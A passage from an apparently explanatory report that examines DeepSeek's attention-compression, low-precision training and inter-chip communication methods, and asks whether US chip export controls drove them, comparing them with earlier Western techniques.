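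The table shows how many values each design stores per token in one layer. Here $n_h$ is the number of heads, $d_h$ the length of each head's key or value, $g$ the number of groups, $d_c$ the length of the latent vector and $d_r$ the length of the position key.

| Design | Formula | With V3's 128 heads of length 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-head attention | $2 n_h d_h$ | 32,768 |
| Grouped-query attention, eight groups | $2 g d_h$ | 2,048 |
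| MLA | $d_c + d_r$ | 576 |
| Multi-query attention | $2 d_h$ | 256 |

MLA stores 1/57 as many values as ordinary attention, but more than twice as many as multi-query attention, Google's method from 2019. Its advantage over multi-query attention is quality. DeepSeek describes MLA's performance as comparable to that of ordinary attention.

### What the saving amounts to

V3 stores 576 values per token in each of its 61 layers, or 35,136 in total. At two bytes each, that is about 70 kilobytes per token. Ordinary attention with the same heads would need about 4 megabytes.

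Zhao and colleagues also give 70 kilobytes for V3, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula reproduces the Qwen and Llama figures. Both models use grouped-query attention, with a key and a value of length 128 for each of eight groups, so they store 2,048 numbers per layer. Qwen has 80 layers and Llama has 126. But the comparison overstates what MLA contributes. Llama's cache is 7.3 times as large as V3's, and MLA accounts for a factor of 3.6. The remaining factor of about two comes from Llama having about twice as many layers.

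Cache size limits how many conversations a chip can serve at once. Suppose a chip has 40 gigabytes free after loading its share of the parameters. With V3's cache, it could hold about 57 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. It could hold seven with Llama's cache, and only one if V3 used ordinary attention with the same heads.

DeepSeek reported that, compared with its earlier 67-billion-parameter dense model, V2 reduced the KV cache by 93.3 percent, raised maximum generation throughput to 5.76 times as much and cut training costs by 42.5 percent. None of these figures isolates the effect of MLA. The older model already used grouped-query attention and had 95 layers to V2's 60, and with those differences the formulas show that V2 stores 82 percent fewer values. The rest of the cache reduction came from storing each value in about six bits instead of sixteen. The change to a mixture-of-experts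 model also contributed to the throughput gain and accounts for nearly all of the training savings.

### Reading fewer tokens

MLA makes each cache entry smaller, but the model still reads every entry for each new token, so the total attention computation grows with the square of the text's length. This is a bigger problem for reasoning models such as R1, which write thousands of tokens before they answer.

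*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek's next step, sparse attention, which the company released in an experimental model in September 2025. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token $s$ a score for its relevance to the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has its own short queries and keys, $q_{t,j}$ and $k_s$, and a weight $w_{t,j}$ for each of its few heads. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text. For a text of $L$ tokens, the main attention work falls from about $L^2$ comparisons to $2{,}048 \times L$. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes much less computation.

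DeepSeek added the indexer to a model it had already trained. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which earlier tokens the full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion more tokens, with the indexer selecting which tokens to attend to. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard tests and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. DeepSeek reported a significant speed-up on long texts. The method does not shrink the cache, because each new token may need a different selection of earlier tokens.

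V4, released in April 2026, also reduces the number of entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which the model interleaves:

- Compressed sparse attention merges each short run of tokens into one entry, using learned weights, and then lets an indexer choose which entries to read.
- Heavily compressed attention merges much longer runs and reads all the resulting entries.

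In the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). A million-token text becomes about 7,800 entries in each of those 20 layers. All 41 layers also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one.

DeepSeek estimates that, after a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic that V3.2 needs to produce a token, and 10 percent of the cache. V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the arithmetic and 7 percent of the cache. DeepSeek also estimates that V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size required by grouped-query attention with eight groups and 16-bit numbers. For a model with 61 layers, that would mean roughly 5 gigabytes instead of 250.

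Part of the reduction in cache comes from storing most of it in eight-bit numbers. V4-Flash also has only 13 billion active parameters, about a third of V3.2's 37 billion, so attention accounts for only part of its reduction in arithmetic. The savings also depend on the length of the text. On a short text, where attention takes little arithmetic, V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic overall than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters.

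### The same problem at Western labs

American labs were working on ways for models to attend to fewer tokens well before the export controls. In the 2019 paper on multi-query attention, Shazeer also tested a model whose decoder attended only to the current position and the 31 before it. This halved the decoder's time per token, and the translation score fell by only 0.1. OpenAI published a sparse attention design the same year, and its 2020 model GPT-3 alternated between full-attention layers and layers that attend mainly to nearby tokens.

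The clearest Western parallel to MLA comes from Character.AI, a chatbot company that Shazeer co-founded in November 2021, according to Contrary Research. In June 2024, a month after V2 appeared, the company described how it served its users. According to AINews's summary, Character.AI used multi-query attention in every layer, which made the cache eight times smaller than with the grouped-query attention common in open models. Only one layer in six attended to the whole conversation, while the others attended to the last 1,024 tokens. Several layers also shared one cache.

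The short windows save more memory as a conversation grows. They reduce the cache to 27 percent of its full size at 8,000 tokens and to 18 percent at 100,000. Character.AI said that all three methods together shrank the cache more than twentyfold, and that its serving costs had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022. No export rule limited which chips the company could buy, but running a very popular chatbot gave it enough reason to save memory.

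Other companies used similar designs. *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention*, published by the American company Databricks, reports that a design closely related to Character.AI's used much less memory and ran faster without losing quality on short or long texts. Google's open model Gemma 3, from March 2025, has five layers with a 1,024-token window for every layer that covers the whole text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, alternates layers that cover the whole text with layers that cover only the last 128 tokens.

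Some labs replaced attention in part of the model. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, describes Griffin, a 2024 design from Google DeepMind. About two thirds of Griffin's sequence-processing blocks are recurrent, meaning they summarise the text so far in a fixed-size memory. The rest use attention over nearby tokens only.

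Chinese labs have drawn on this Western work. In DeepSeek's V4, all attention heads share the same compressed entries, as in multi-query attention, for which DeepSeek cites Shazeer's 2019 paper. DeepSeek also partly credits OpenAI for a component that lets a head give almost no weight to any token. V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, reuses cached entries across layers, as Character.AI had done two years earlier. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 layers with short attention windows and 10 that attend to the whole text.

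### Did the controls lead to MLA?

The export controls could have influenced MLA, which appeared nineteen months after the first chip rules and seven months after the US government stopped sales of the H800. But they cannot explain the general approach, because cache sharing and sparse attention both date from 2019.

Nvidia slowed the H800's links between chips within a server, and MLA does little to offset that. It saves memory space and memory bandwidth, and the H800 had as much of both as the H100. MLA's smaller cache also reduces traffic when one group of chips processes the user's prompt and another generates the answer, as in DeepSeek's V3 service, but that traffic runs between servers.

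MLA also requires more arithmetic for each stored token than ordinary attention. With the shortcut described above, each head multiplies its query by 576 stored numbers and then uses 512 of them in a weighted sum, while an ordinary head of length 128 uses 128 numbers in each step. Across V3's 128 heads, MLA does about 242 operations for every byte it reads from the cache.

In the time it takes to read one byte from memory, an H800 or H100 can do about 295 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. MLA needs nearly that many per byte, so it uses almost all of these chips' processing speed and memory bandwidth. An H20 can do only 37, so MLA's arithmetic would take more than six times as long as the reading. Grouped-query attention with eight groups would process the same text nearly twice as fast on an H20, although its cache would be 3.6 times as large.

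MLA therefore suits the H800 and the H100, which American labs could buy freely, equally well. It suits the H20 badly, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have designed it for the weaker chips that were legal in China from 2024. Sparse attention suits the H20 better because it reduces arithmetic as well as memory reads.

A lab that cannot buy more chips gains a lot from fitting several times as many conversations on each one. DeepSeek faced this problem. The costs it published for V3.2 in December 2025 came from a live service running on H800s, a chip that Nvidia had been barred from selling to China for more than two years. An American lab would more likely have replaced such chips with newer ones.

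But the timing casts doubt on this explanation for MLA. DeepSeek had relatively few users when it designed V2, and its well-known outages came in January 2025, eight months after V2's release. In the July 2024 interview in which he complained about the chip bans, Liang Wenfeng instead traced MLA to a young researcher who had become interested in how attention designs were evolving and thought of an alternative. He said a team then spent several months getting it to work. The shortage may still have made DeepSeek more willing to spend months on the idea, though a wish to sell its service cheaply would have had the same effect.

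The case for scarcity as a cause is stronger for the later designs. DeepSeek developed them after it had run short of serving capacity, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the amount of computation attention requires as an obstacle to both deployment and further training. But it presents this as a weakness of open models in general and does not mention export controls in that argument. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who visited nine Chinese labs in April 2026, writes in *Eight Days in China* that their researchers "do more with less, because they have had to". This is an informed impression, but White did not compare their methods with those of American labs.

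If the controls were the main cause, other Chinese labs should have made similar savings, but Alibaba at first did not. Its Qwen-2.5 72B, released four months after V2, used Google's grouped-query attention and stored as many values per layer as Meta's Llama 3.1. Zhipu later adopted both MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention, while MiniMax moved from a partly recurrent design to full attention and then to a largely sparse one. Tan and colleagues conclude that attention designs are becoming more diverse. In their survey, models that combine several kinds of attention or memory rose from none of six in 2022 and 2023 to 17 of 27 in 2026. The same export rules applied to all these labs, so the rules cannot explain why they chose such different designs.

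### Did American labs just use more compute?

Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had reduced the calculations in attention "by an order of magnitude". That is about right for V4-Flash, which needs a tenth of the arithmetic V3.2 does at a million tokens, though some of that reduction comes from V4-Flash being a smaller model. V4-Pro needs a little over a quarter of V3.2's arithmetic.

Burke's account of American labs is mostly wrong. Google published multi-query attention three years before the first chip controls and used it in PaLM. Character.AI was running a heavily compressed cache by the time DeepSeek introduced MLA. Some American models used ordinary attention for longer, and Ainslie and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA, from 2023, as an example. But DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model, released later that year, also used ordinary attention.

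DeepSeek did improve on the published Western methods while chips were scarce, so a narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. The Western designs described above mostly save computation by ignoring distant tokens in some layers, whatever those tokens contain. DeepSeek trained its models to select relevant tokens, and then combined this with heavy compression in a leading model.

It is unknown whether American labs had anything comparable. In February 2024, more than two years before V4, Google offered a model that could read a million tokens, but it has not published how the model's attention works. Google may have found its own efficient method or used more chips, as Burke describes.

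## Training in eight-bit and four-bit numbers

DeepSeek also reduced the compute needed for each multiplication by training V3 mostly with eight-bit numbers (FP8). Most large models with published methods had used sixteen bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, and the errors can ruin a training run that takes weeks.

### How eight bits store a number

A computer stores a floating-point number in much the same way as scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several bits give the exponent, and the rest (the mantissa) give the digits. E4M3, the eight-bit format that DeepSeek used, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Apart from zero and a few special cases, a number in this format equals

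$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-7} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{8}\right)$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the exponent (0 to 15) and $m$ is the mantissa (0 to 7). If $e$ is 8 and $m$ is 4, for example, the number is 2 × 1.5, or 3. The next number up is 3.25, so a result of 3.1 has to become 3.

The largest number in E4M3 is 448, and the smallest positive number is 1/512. Another eight-bit format, E5M2, uses one more bit for the exponent and one fewer for the mantissa, so it reaches 57,344 but its steps are twice as coarse. BF16, the usual sixteen-bit format for training, has a far wider range than either, and its steps are 16 times finer than E4M3's.

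Going from sixteen bits to eight halves the memory each number takes and the time needed to move it. The H100 and H800 also multiply FP8 numbers twice as fast as sixteen-bit ones. Training as a whole speeds up by less, because some of the work still needs numbers with more bits. *μnit Scaling* (2025) measured a speedup of 25 to 33 percent for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

### How rounding and overflow spoil training

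Training changes parameters in very small steps, and rounding can erase those steps. Suppose a parameter is 1 and the software adds 0.01. The next E4M3 number above 1 is 1.125, so the sum rounds back to 1, however often the software repeats the addition. Labs therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in a longer format and make an FP8 copy for the multiplications.

Numbers above 448 overflow, and very small ones become zero. To avoid this, the software multiplies numbers by a scale factor before rounding them and reverses the scaling afterwards. It usually chooses one factor for a whole table of numbers, so that the largest lands on 448. A single outlier can then spoil the rest, as in this example:

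| Original number | After rounding with one shared scale | After rounding with a separate scale for the small numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.039 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0.078 | 0.07 |
| 8,960 | 8,960 | 8,960 |

The software divides everything by 20 to fit 8,960 into the format. The four small numbers then fall near the bottom of the range, where E4M3 has only multiples of 1/512, and three of them become identical. Block-wise scaling gives each small group of numbers its own factor. If the outlier is in another block, the software can multiply the small numbers by 6,400, which gives 128, 192, 320 and 448. E4M3 happens to represent all four exactly, but most numbers would still have a rounding error of up to about 6 percent, and any small numbers in the outlier's own block would still lose precision.

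Outliers are common in language models. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) notes that they are important to what the models can do, so engineers can't simply remove them. SwiGLU, a widely used component of feed-forward networks, makes the outliers larger.

### FP8 before DeepSeek-V3

Researchers were training neural networks with eight-bit floating-point numbers well before the export controls. In 2019 a team at IBM used one format for prediction and another, with a wider range, for gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. *Unit Scaling* (2023) also lists a 2021 proposal from Tesla.

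*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022) proposed E4M3 and E5M2 as common formats. Researchers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel published it that September, a month before the first chip rules. They trained language models with up to 175 billion parameters in simulated FP8, rounding the inputs to FP8 values but doing the arithmetic in sixteen bits. The experiment therefore tested the formats but not the chips. Three quarters of the way through training, the largest model had a perplexity of 6.68, against 6.65 for the same model in sixteen bits.

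Nvidia's H100 could do arithmetic in FP8. Nvidia's software for this, Transformer Engine, used FP8 for the multiplications but stored parameters and gradients in longer formats. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft paper, extended FP8 to gradients, traffic between chips and part of the records the optimiser uses to decide each adjustment to the parameters. This cut the memory for parameters, gradients and these records from 16 bytes per parameter to 6.

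Their system trained a 175-billion-parameter model on H100s 21 percent faster than BF16 did when each chip handled the same amount of text at a time, and 75 percent faster when they used the freed memory to handle more text at once. They trained this model on only 40 billion tokens, while V3 was trained on 370 times as many.

A month after Microsoft's paper, the American start-up Inflection AI announced that it had trained its Inflection-2 model in FP8 mixed precision on 5,000 H100s. It reported using about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3 needed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DeepSeek was the first to validate FP8 training "on an extremely large-scale model". Because Inflection-2 came earlier, this can be true only of methods that labs have described in detail. Zhao and colleagues later made the narrower claim that no open-source large model before V3 had used FP8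 for training.

### V3's recipe

DeepSeek cites Microsoft's paper as one of its inspirations. Its own method scales numbers in smaller groups and corrects a weakness in Nvidia's chips:

1. The software divides each token's activations (the numbers the model computes for it) into tiles of 1×128, and the parameters into blocks of 128×128. A token's vector of 7,168 numbers therefore has 56 scales. The software sets each scale from the largest number in the tile at that moment, while earlier systems estimated it from previous training steps.
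2. The chip multiplies activations and parameters in FP8. It does the same for the two multiplications that produce gradients.
3. After every 128 products, the software moves the partial sum into a 32-bit register, applies the scales and continues adding there.
4. Sensitive parts of the model keep 16 or 32 bits. These include the attention computation, the router and the first and last layers. The master copy of the parameters has 32 bits.

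Small groups need less range, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 throughout, where earlier systems used the coarser E5M2 for gradients.

The third step is necessary because Hopper chips add up FP8 products inaccurately. They keep only 13 binary places below the leading digit of the largest number in the sum. If the running total is 1,024, the chip ignores anything below 0.125, so adding 0.1 a thousand times would leave the total at 1,024. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. Moving the partial sums out early keeps them small. Two groups of threads take turns, so one can multiply while the other moves its results.

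DeepSeek tested the method against BF16 on two smaller models. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens. In both cases the loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 result. Each run used less than a tenth as many tokens as V3's training, and DeepSeek did not train V3 itself in BF16 for comparison. It did report that V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes.

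DeepSeek tried a simpler approach that also used 128×128 blocks for activation gradients, but the 16-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens.

### How much FP8 saved

DeepSeek has not published V3's overall speed-up from FP8. If it was 25 to 33 percent, as in *μnit Scaling*, the main stage of training would have taken 68 to 72 days in BF16 instead of 54, and cost about $7 million instead of $5.3 million. The saving is useful but much smaller than the one from the mixture-of-experts design.

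The chips' average speed also suggests a modest gain from FP8. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token implies that each H800 performed about 390 trillion operations a second, a fifth of its FP8 peak. Meta reported around 400 trillion per chip for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in BF16 on H100s. FP8 seems to have made up for the time a mixture-of-experts model loses to communication and other overheads, but it did not make DeepSeek's chips faster than Meta's.

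### Did the chip shortage lead DeepSeek to FP8?

American companies developed the formats and ran the first large experiments, so the controls did not create FP8 training, though they may have influenced when DeepSeek adopted it. Zhao and colleagues' account implies that V2 was not trained in FP8, because DeepSeek released it as an open model in May 2024. The company therefore adopted FP8 after H800 sales had ended and chips had become harder to get.

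FP8 speeds up arithmetic and reduces memory use and traffic, all of which help a lab that is short of chips. It helps less with the H800's slow links. The experts' results are still sent in BF16, so FP8 cuts the traffic to and from the experts by only a quarter. Faster arithmetic also leaves less time for communication to run in the background.

Chips sold in the West produced the same inaccurate sums that DeepSeek corrected for, so the correction was not a response to inferior chips. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) tested the H100 and H200 and found the same precision of 13 binary places. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) points out that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, Hopper's FP8 sums are less precise than 32-bit numbers. Intel's Gaudi chips, by contrast, add FP8 products in full 32-bit precision, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO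 for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025). Any American lab training in FP8 on H100s could have used DeepSeek's correction.

Block-wise scaling wasn't a specifically Chinese idea either. Microsoft and several American chip companies had published a similar approach in 2023, and Nvidia had announced support for it in Blackwell before V3 appeared. DeepSeek acknowledges both. Its contribution was to make the method work on Hopper, demonstrate it on a very large model and publish the details.

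Moonshot, another Chinese lab under the same export controls, trained Kimi K2 on H800s in 2025. It stored some activations in FP8 but did the arithmetic in sixteen bits, because early tests suggested that FP8 could harm quality. A chip shortage alone therefore does not seem to be enough to make a lab accept that risk.

### Why had so few Western labs published it?

Some Western labs, including Meta, did train in sixteen bits. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 31 million H100 hours. A 25 percent speed-up from FP8 would have saved about 6 million hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes for an H800, the saving would be roughly $12 million, more than twice the cost of training V3.

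This is some of the best evidence for the scarcity claim in this area, because Meta had plenty of chips and passed up a large saving that a lab with few chips took. But when Meta planned the run, the most detailed published test at that scale was Microsoft's, which covered only 40 billion tokens. A failed run could have cost more than FP8 would have saved.

Training in FP8 could fail. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss project that switched to FP8 after training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens. Training sped up by 26 percent, and the loss at first rose by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens, the loss rose much further, and the team went back to BF16. In *μnit Scaling*, an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model also failed to train properly in FP8. Other labs could not use FP8 because they had older chips such as the A100, which has no FP8 units.

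Other labs used FP8 but said little about how. Inflection announced the format and the number of chips but did not explain its training method. In April 2025, four months after V3 appeared, Meta said it was training its largest Llama 4 model in FP8 on 32,000 chips. A run of that size takes a long time to prepare, so Meta may have chosen FP8 before it saw DeepSeek's results.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not described the number formats they used for their leading models of 2023 and 2024, so they may have used FP8 before DeepSeek did, or not at all. Their secrecy may have made DeepSeek's methods look newer than they were.

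In September 2025, Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described FP8 training as "now widely adopted". The company trained an FP8 model for comparison, partly following DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek probably sped up the spread of FP8 training in America as well as in China.

### From eight bits to four

A four-bit number (FP4) can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these, so good scaling matters even more. In MXFP4, an open standard, every 32 numbers share an eight-bit scale. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, has a scale for every 16 numbers, and that scale can be adjusted more finely.

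In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP4 and once in FP8. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1 percent above the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 percent above it at the end. The FP4 model scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for the FP8 model. It was weaker on coding, scoring 56.7 against 59.5.

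Training broke down when Nvidia used FP4 for every linear layer (the layers that multiply by a table of parameters), so Nvidia kept 16 percent of them in BF16. It also mixed numbers in groups of 16 before rounding to spread out the outliers. If one number in a group is 16 and the rest are zero, for instance, the mixing turns them into sixteen numbers of size 4. The software rounded gradients up or down at random, choosing the nearer value more often so that the results average to the original number. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.5 three times in five and 0 otherwise.

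*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how Nvidia then used FP4 to train a full product with 120 billion parameters, 12.7 billion of them active, on 25 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half as many as V3. By the end, 7 percent of the parameters had gradients of exactly zero, partly because FP4 had rounded very small values to zero. The model still performed about as well as others of its size. In October 2026, *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reported closing the gap with BF16 using MXFP4, the open format.

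Export controls put Chinese labs at a disadvantage in four-bit training. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers four to six times as fast as BF16, but the Hopper chips that Nvidia has had permission to sell in China have no FP4 units. Researchers without Blackwell have to simulate the arithmetic, which takes more compute. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) needed 32 A800s to simulate FP4 training and 16 for the same training in BF16. Nvidia, which designs the best chips, has so far led in four-bit training.

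Labs can still store a model in FP4 on older chips. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with the expert parameters of gpt-oss-120b. It used MXFP4, which takes 4.25 bits per number including the scale, and the model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight months later, *DeepSeek-V4* described a similar step. DeepSeek adapted the model to FP4 expert parameters during the last phase of training. The software converts them to FP8 for the calculation, so on existing chips this saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek expects that future chips could make this combination of FP4 and FP8 a third more efficient.

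Chinese chips have also influenced DeepSeek's choice of formats. In August 2025 the company said it had chosen V3.1's scale format, UE8M0, for the coming generation of domestic chips. UE8M0 allows only powers of two as scales. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so a chip needs very little circuitry for it. But UE8M0 and MXFP4 belong to the same open standard, which seven Western companies backed in 2023, and Blackwell also supports UE8M0.

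This is a clearer effect of the controls than anything in V3's recipe, because restrictions on Nvidia's chips give DeepSeek a strong reason to prepare for Chinese ones. It makes the model easier to run on those chips but does not reduce the compute the model needs. In the short term, moving to Chinese hardware could make training less efficient. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip of 2025, had no FP8 units, so a lab that moved its training to that chip would have lost the speed DeepSeek gained from FP8.

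## Working around the slow links of the H800 chip

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that Nvidia reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the H800 chips, "for regulatory compliance", and they list design decisions they made to suit the slower links. This is the most direct evidence in V3 for the scarcity claim, and Thompson's argument that the model only makes sense on an H800 relies largely on these decisions.

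### Why the chips have to exchange data

Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model, because the chips also hold gradients, the optimiser's records and intermediate results. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the total for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model at nearly 13,000 gigabytes, which would fill about 160 H100s. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips. DeepSeek divided V3's training in three ways at once, and each produces its own traffic:

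- Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips. Each stage passes its results to the next.
- Expert parallelism spreads the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Tokens travel to their experts and back.
- Data parallelism gives different groups of chips different texts. The groups have to combine their gradients so that all copies of the model stay the same.

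The expert traffic is the hardest to manage. Each of V3's 58 expert layers needs one exchange to send tokens to the experts, which cannot start work until their tokens arrive, and another to collect the results. That makes 116 exchanges in the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and another 116 in the backward pass, which produces the gradients.

### NVLink and InfiniBand

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s sat in 256 servers of eight chips each. NVLink connects the chips inside a server, and a network called InfiniBand connects the servers. The H800's NVLink speed is usually given as 400 gigabytes a second, but that counts both directions, so each chip can send 200 gigabytes a second.

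| Speed in each direction, per chip | H800 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, inside a server | 200 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| InfiniBand, between servers | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

In practice, DeepSeek got about 160 gigabytes a second from NVLink and 40 from InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues present the InfiniBand cards, one for each chip, as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's own H100 server, the DGX H100, also has eight cards of the same speed. Data therefore moved between servers no more slowly in DeepSeek's cluster than in an ordinary H100 cluster, and InfiniBand was the slowest link in both. Reducing InfiniBand traffic addresses a problem that American labs had too.

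### At most four servers per token

Each of the eight servers holds 32 of a layer's experts. Sending a separate copy of a token to each of its eight experts could take eight transfers over InfiniBand. DeepSeek instead sends one copy to each server that holds any of those experts, and a chip there forwards it over NVLink to the other chips that need it. If the router chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread across 5.3 servers on average, so forwarding alone would save about a third of the transfers.

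DeepSeek also limited the router to experts on at most four servers. Zhao and colleagues explain that this "mitigates the bottleneck of IB [InfiniBand] communication".

The method works because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, NVLink could pass on 3.2 copies in the time InfiniBand took to deliver one. With four servers, V3 could have used 13 experts per token at the same communication cost. It used eight, or two per server when they were spread over all four, so even the slowed NVLink usually had capacity to spare. The limit relieves InfiniBand by using NVLink more, so it does nothing to make up for the NVLink cut. It would work at least as well on H100s, where the gap between the two links is wider.

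The four-server limit means the router sometimes has to pass over a suitable expert on a fifth server. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4 and redesigned how it divides the work among chips, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek seems to have accepted the limit because of the network and dropped it when it could.

### Calculating while the data travel

Even with the four-server limit, V3's communication takes about as long as its calculation. DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, lets the chips do both at the same time. It divides the text into small portions called micro-batches and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another:

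1. The software breaks each pass into attention, sending tokens to experts, the experts' calculations and collecting the results.
2. It interleaves the steps of the two passes, so that a chip calculates for one micro-batch while data for the other are on their way.
3. Micro-batches enter the pipeline from both ends, so that chips usually have a forward and a backward pass available to pair. This also shortens the idle periods when the pipeline fills and empties, but it requires two copies of the model's parameters.

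Suppose a chip processes 20 micro-batches, each needing 10 milliseconds of calculation and 10 of communication. If the chip alternates between the two, the work takes 400 milliseconds. If it instead handles the communication for one micro-batch while calculating the next, only the last transfer adds to the calculation time. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, which would slow each calculation to about 11.8 milliseconds. The total is then 20 × 11.8 + 10, or about 246 milliseconds.

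| | One after the other | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Communication takes 10 ms | 400 ms | 246 ms |
| Communication takes 5 ms | 300 ms | 241 ms |

In this example, a lab with links twice as fast has a large advantage if no lab uses overlap, but almost none if every lab does. Overlap still saves the lab with fast links about a fifth of its time, so that lab also has a reason to use it.

DeepSeek gives reasons for DualPipe besides slow links. Zhao and colleagues also credit it with reducing idle time and balancing memory use, and in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek expects an advantage even "without a heavy communication burden". With DualPipe, the chips were still idle for about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in a training step because of gaps in the pipeline.

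The main ideas came from outside DeepSeek. Chimera, a 2021 method from ETH Zurich, fed a pipeline from both ends. Microsoft's Tutel overlapped expert traffic with calculation in June 2022, before the first chip rules. Zero Bubble, from Sea AI Lab in Singapore, split the backward pass so part of it could fill gaps in the schedule. DeepSeek combined such ideas for a very large model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that feeding the pipeline from both ends turned out to be unnecessary. Engineers can cut the schedule in half and avoid storing a second copy of the parameters.

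### Processing units and low-level instructions

The 20 processing units that DeepSeek set aside move data in and out of memory buffers and pass it between InfiniBand and NVLink. They also add up the experts' outputs and convert number formats. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek complain that this work leaves "fewer resources available for actual computation" and ask chip makers for separate communication hardware. When serving users, DeepSeek has the network cards handle traffic to and from the experts, so the processing units are free to calculate.

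DeepSeek's engineers programmed the communication partly in PTX, a low-level instruction set beneath CUDA, the usual system for programming Nvidia chips. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that dedicating processing units to communication was impossible in CUDA and that such optimisation "only makes sense if you are using H800s".

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives PTX a smaller role. Custom PTX instructions and tuning the amount of data sent at a time reduced the communication code's use of the L2 cache. All the processing units share this fast memory, so communication interfered less with the units doing calculations. Setting aside units for communication is also less unusual than Thompson suggests. NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library, runs on a chip's processing units too, and programmers can insert PTX into ordinary CUDA code. The H100 has the same number of units and the same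 cache, so it would benefit in the same way.

### Avoiding tensor parallelism

Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided tensor parallelism, the splitting of a layer's calculations among several chips, in training "due to its inefficiency under limited NVLink bandwidth". Of DeepSeek's measures, this is the one most clearly connected to the export rules. The chips have to add up their partial results before they can continue, and they would normally exchange those results over the link inside a server, which Nvidia slowed.

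A rough calculation shows how much the cut matters. An ordinary dense layer with V3's width and about as much arithmetic per token as one of V3's layers would need roughly 1.2 billion operations per token in the forward pass. Eight chips, each running at 400 trillion operations a second, would finish that in 0.38 microseconds. Each chip would also have to send about 50 kilobytes per token, which takes 0.25 microseconds over the H800's NVLink and 0.11 over the H100's. If the chips wait for the data, H800s would be idle 40 percent of the time and H100s 23 percent.

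DeepSeek also had reasons besides slow links to avoid tensor parallelism. The method helps a large model fit into memory, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that careful memory savings let DeepSeek do without this "costly" technique. It also suits small experts badly on any chip, because splitting them makes their calculations even smaller, which uses the hardware poorly. Nvidia recommends keeping each expert whole, even on its newest systems. A lab training V3 on H100s would probably have kept the experts whole too, though it might have used tensor parallelism for the attention layers.

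### What would an H100 owner have skipped?

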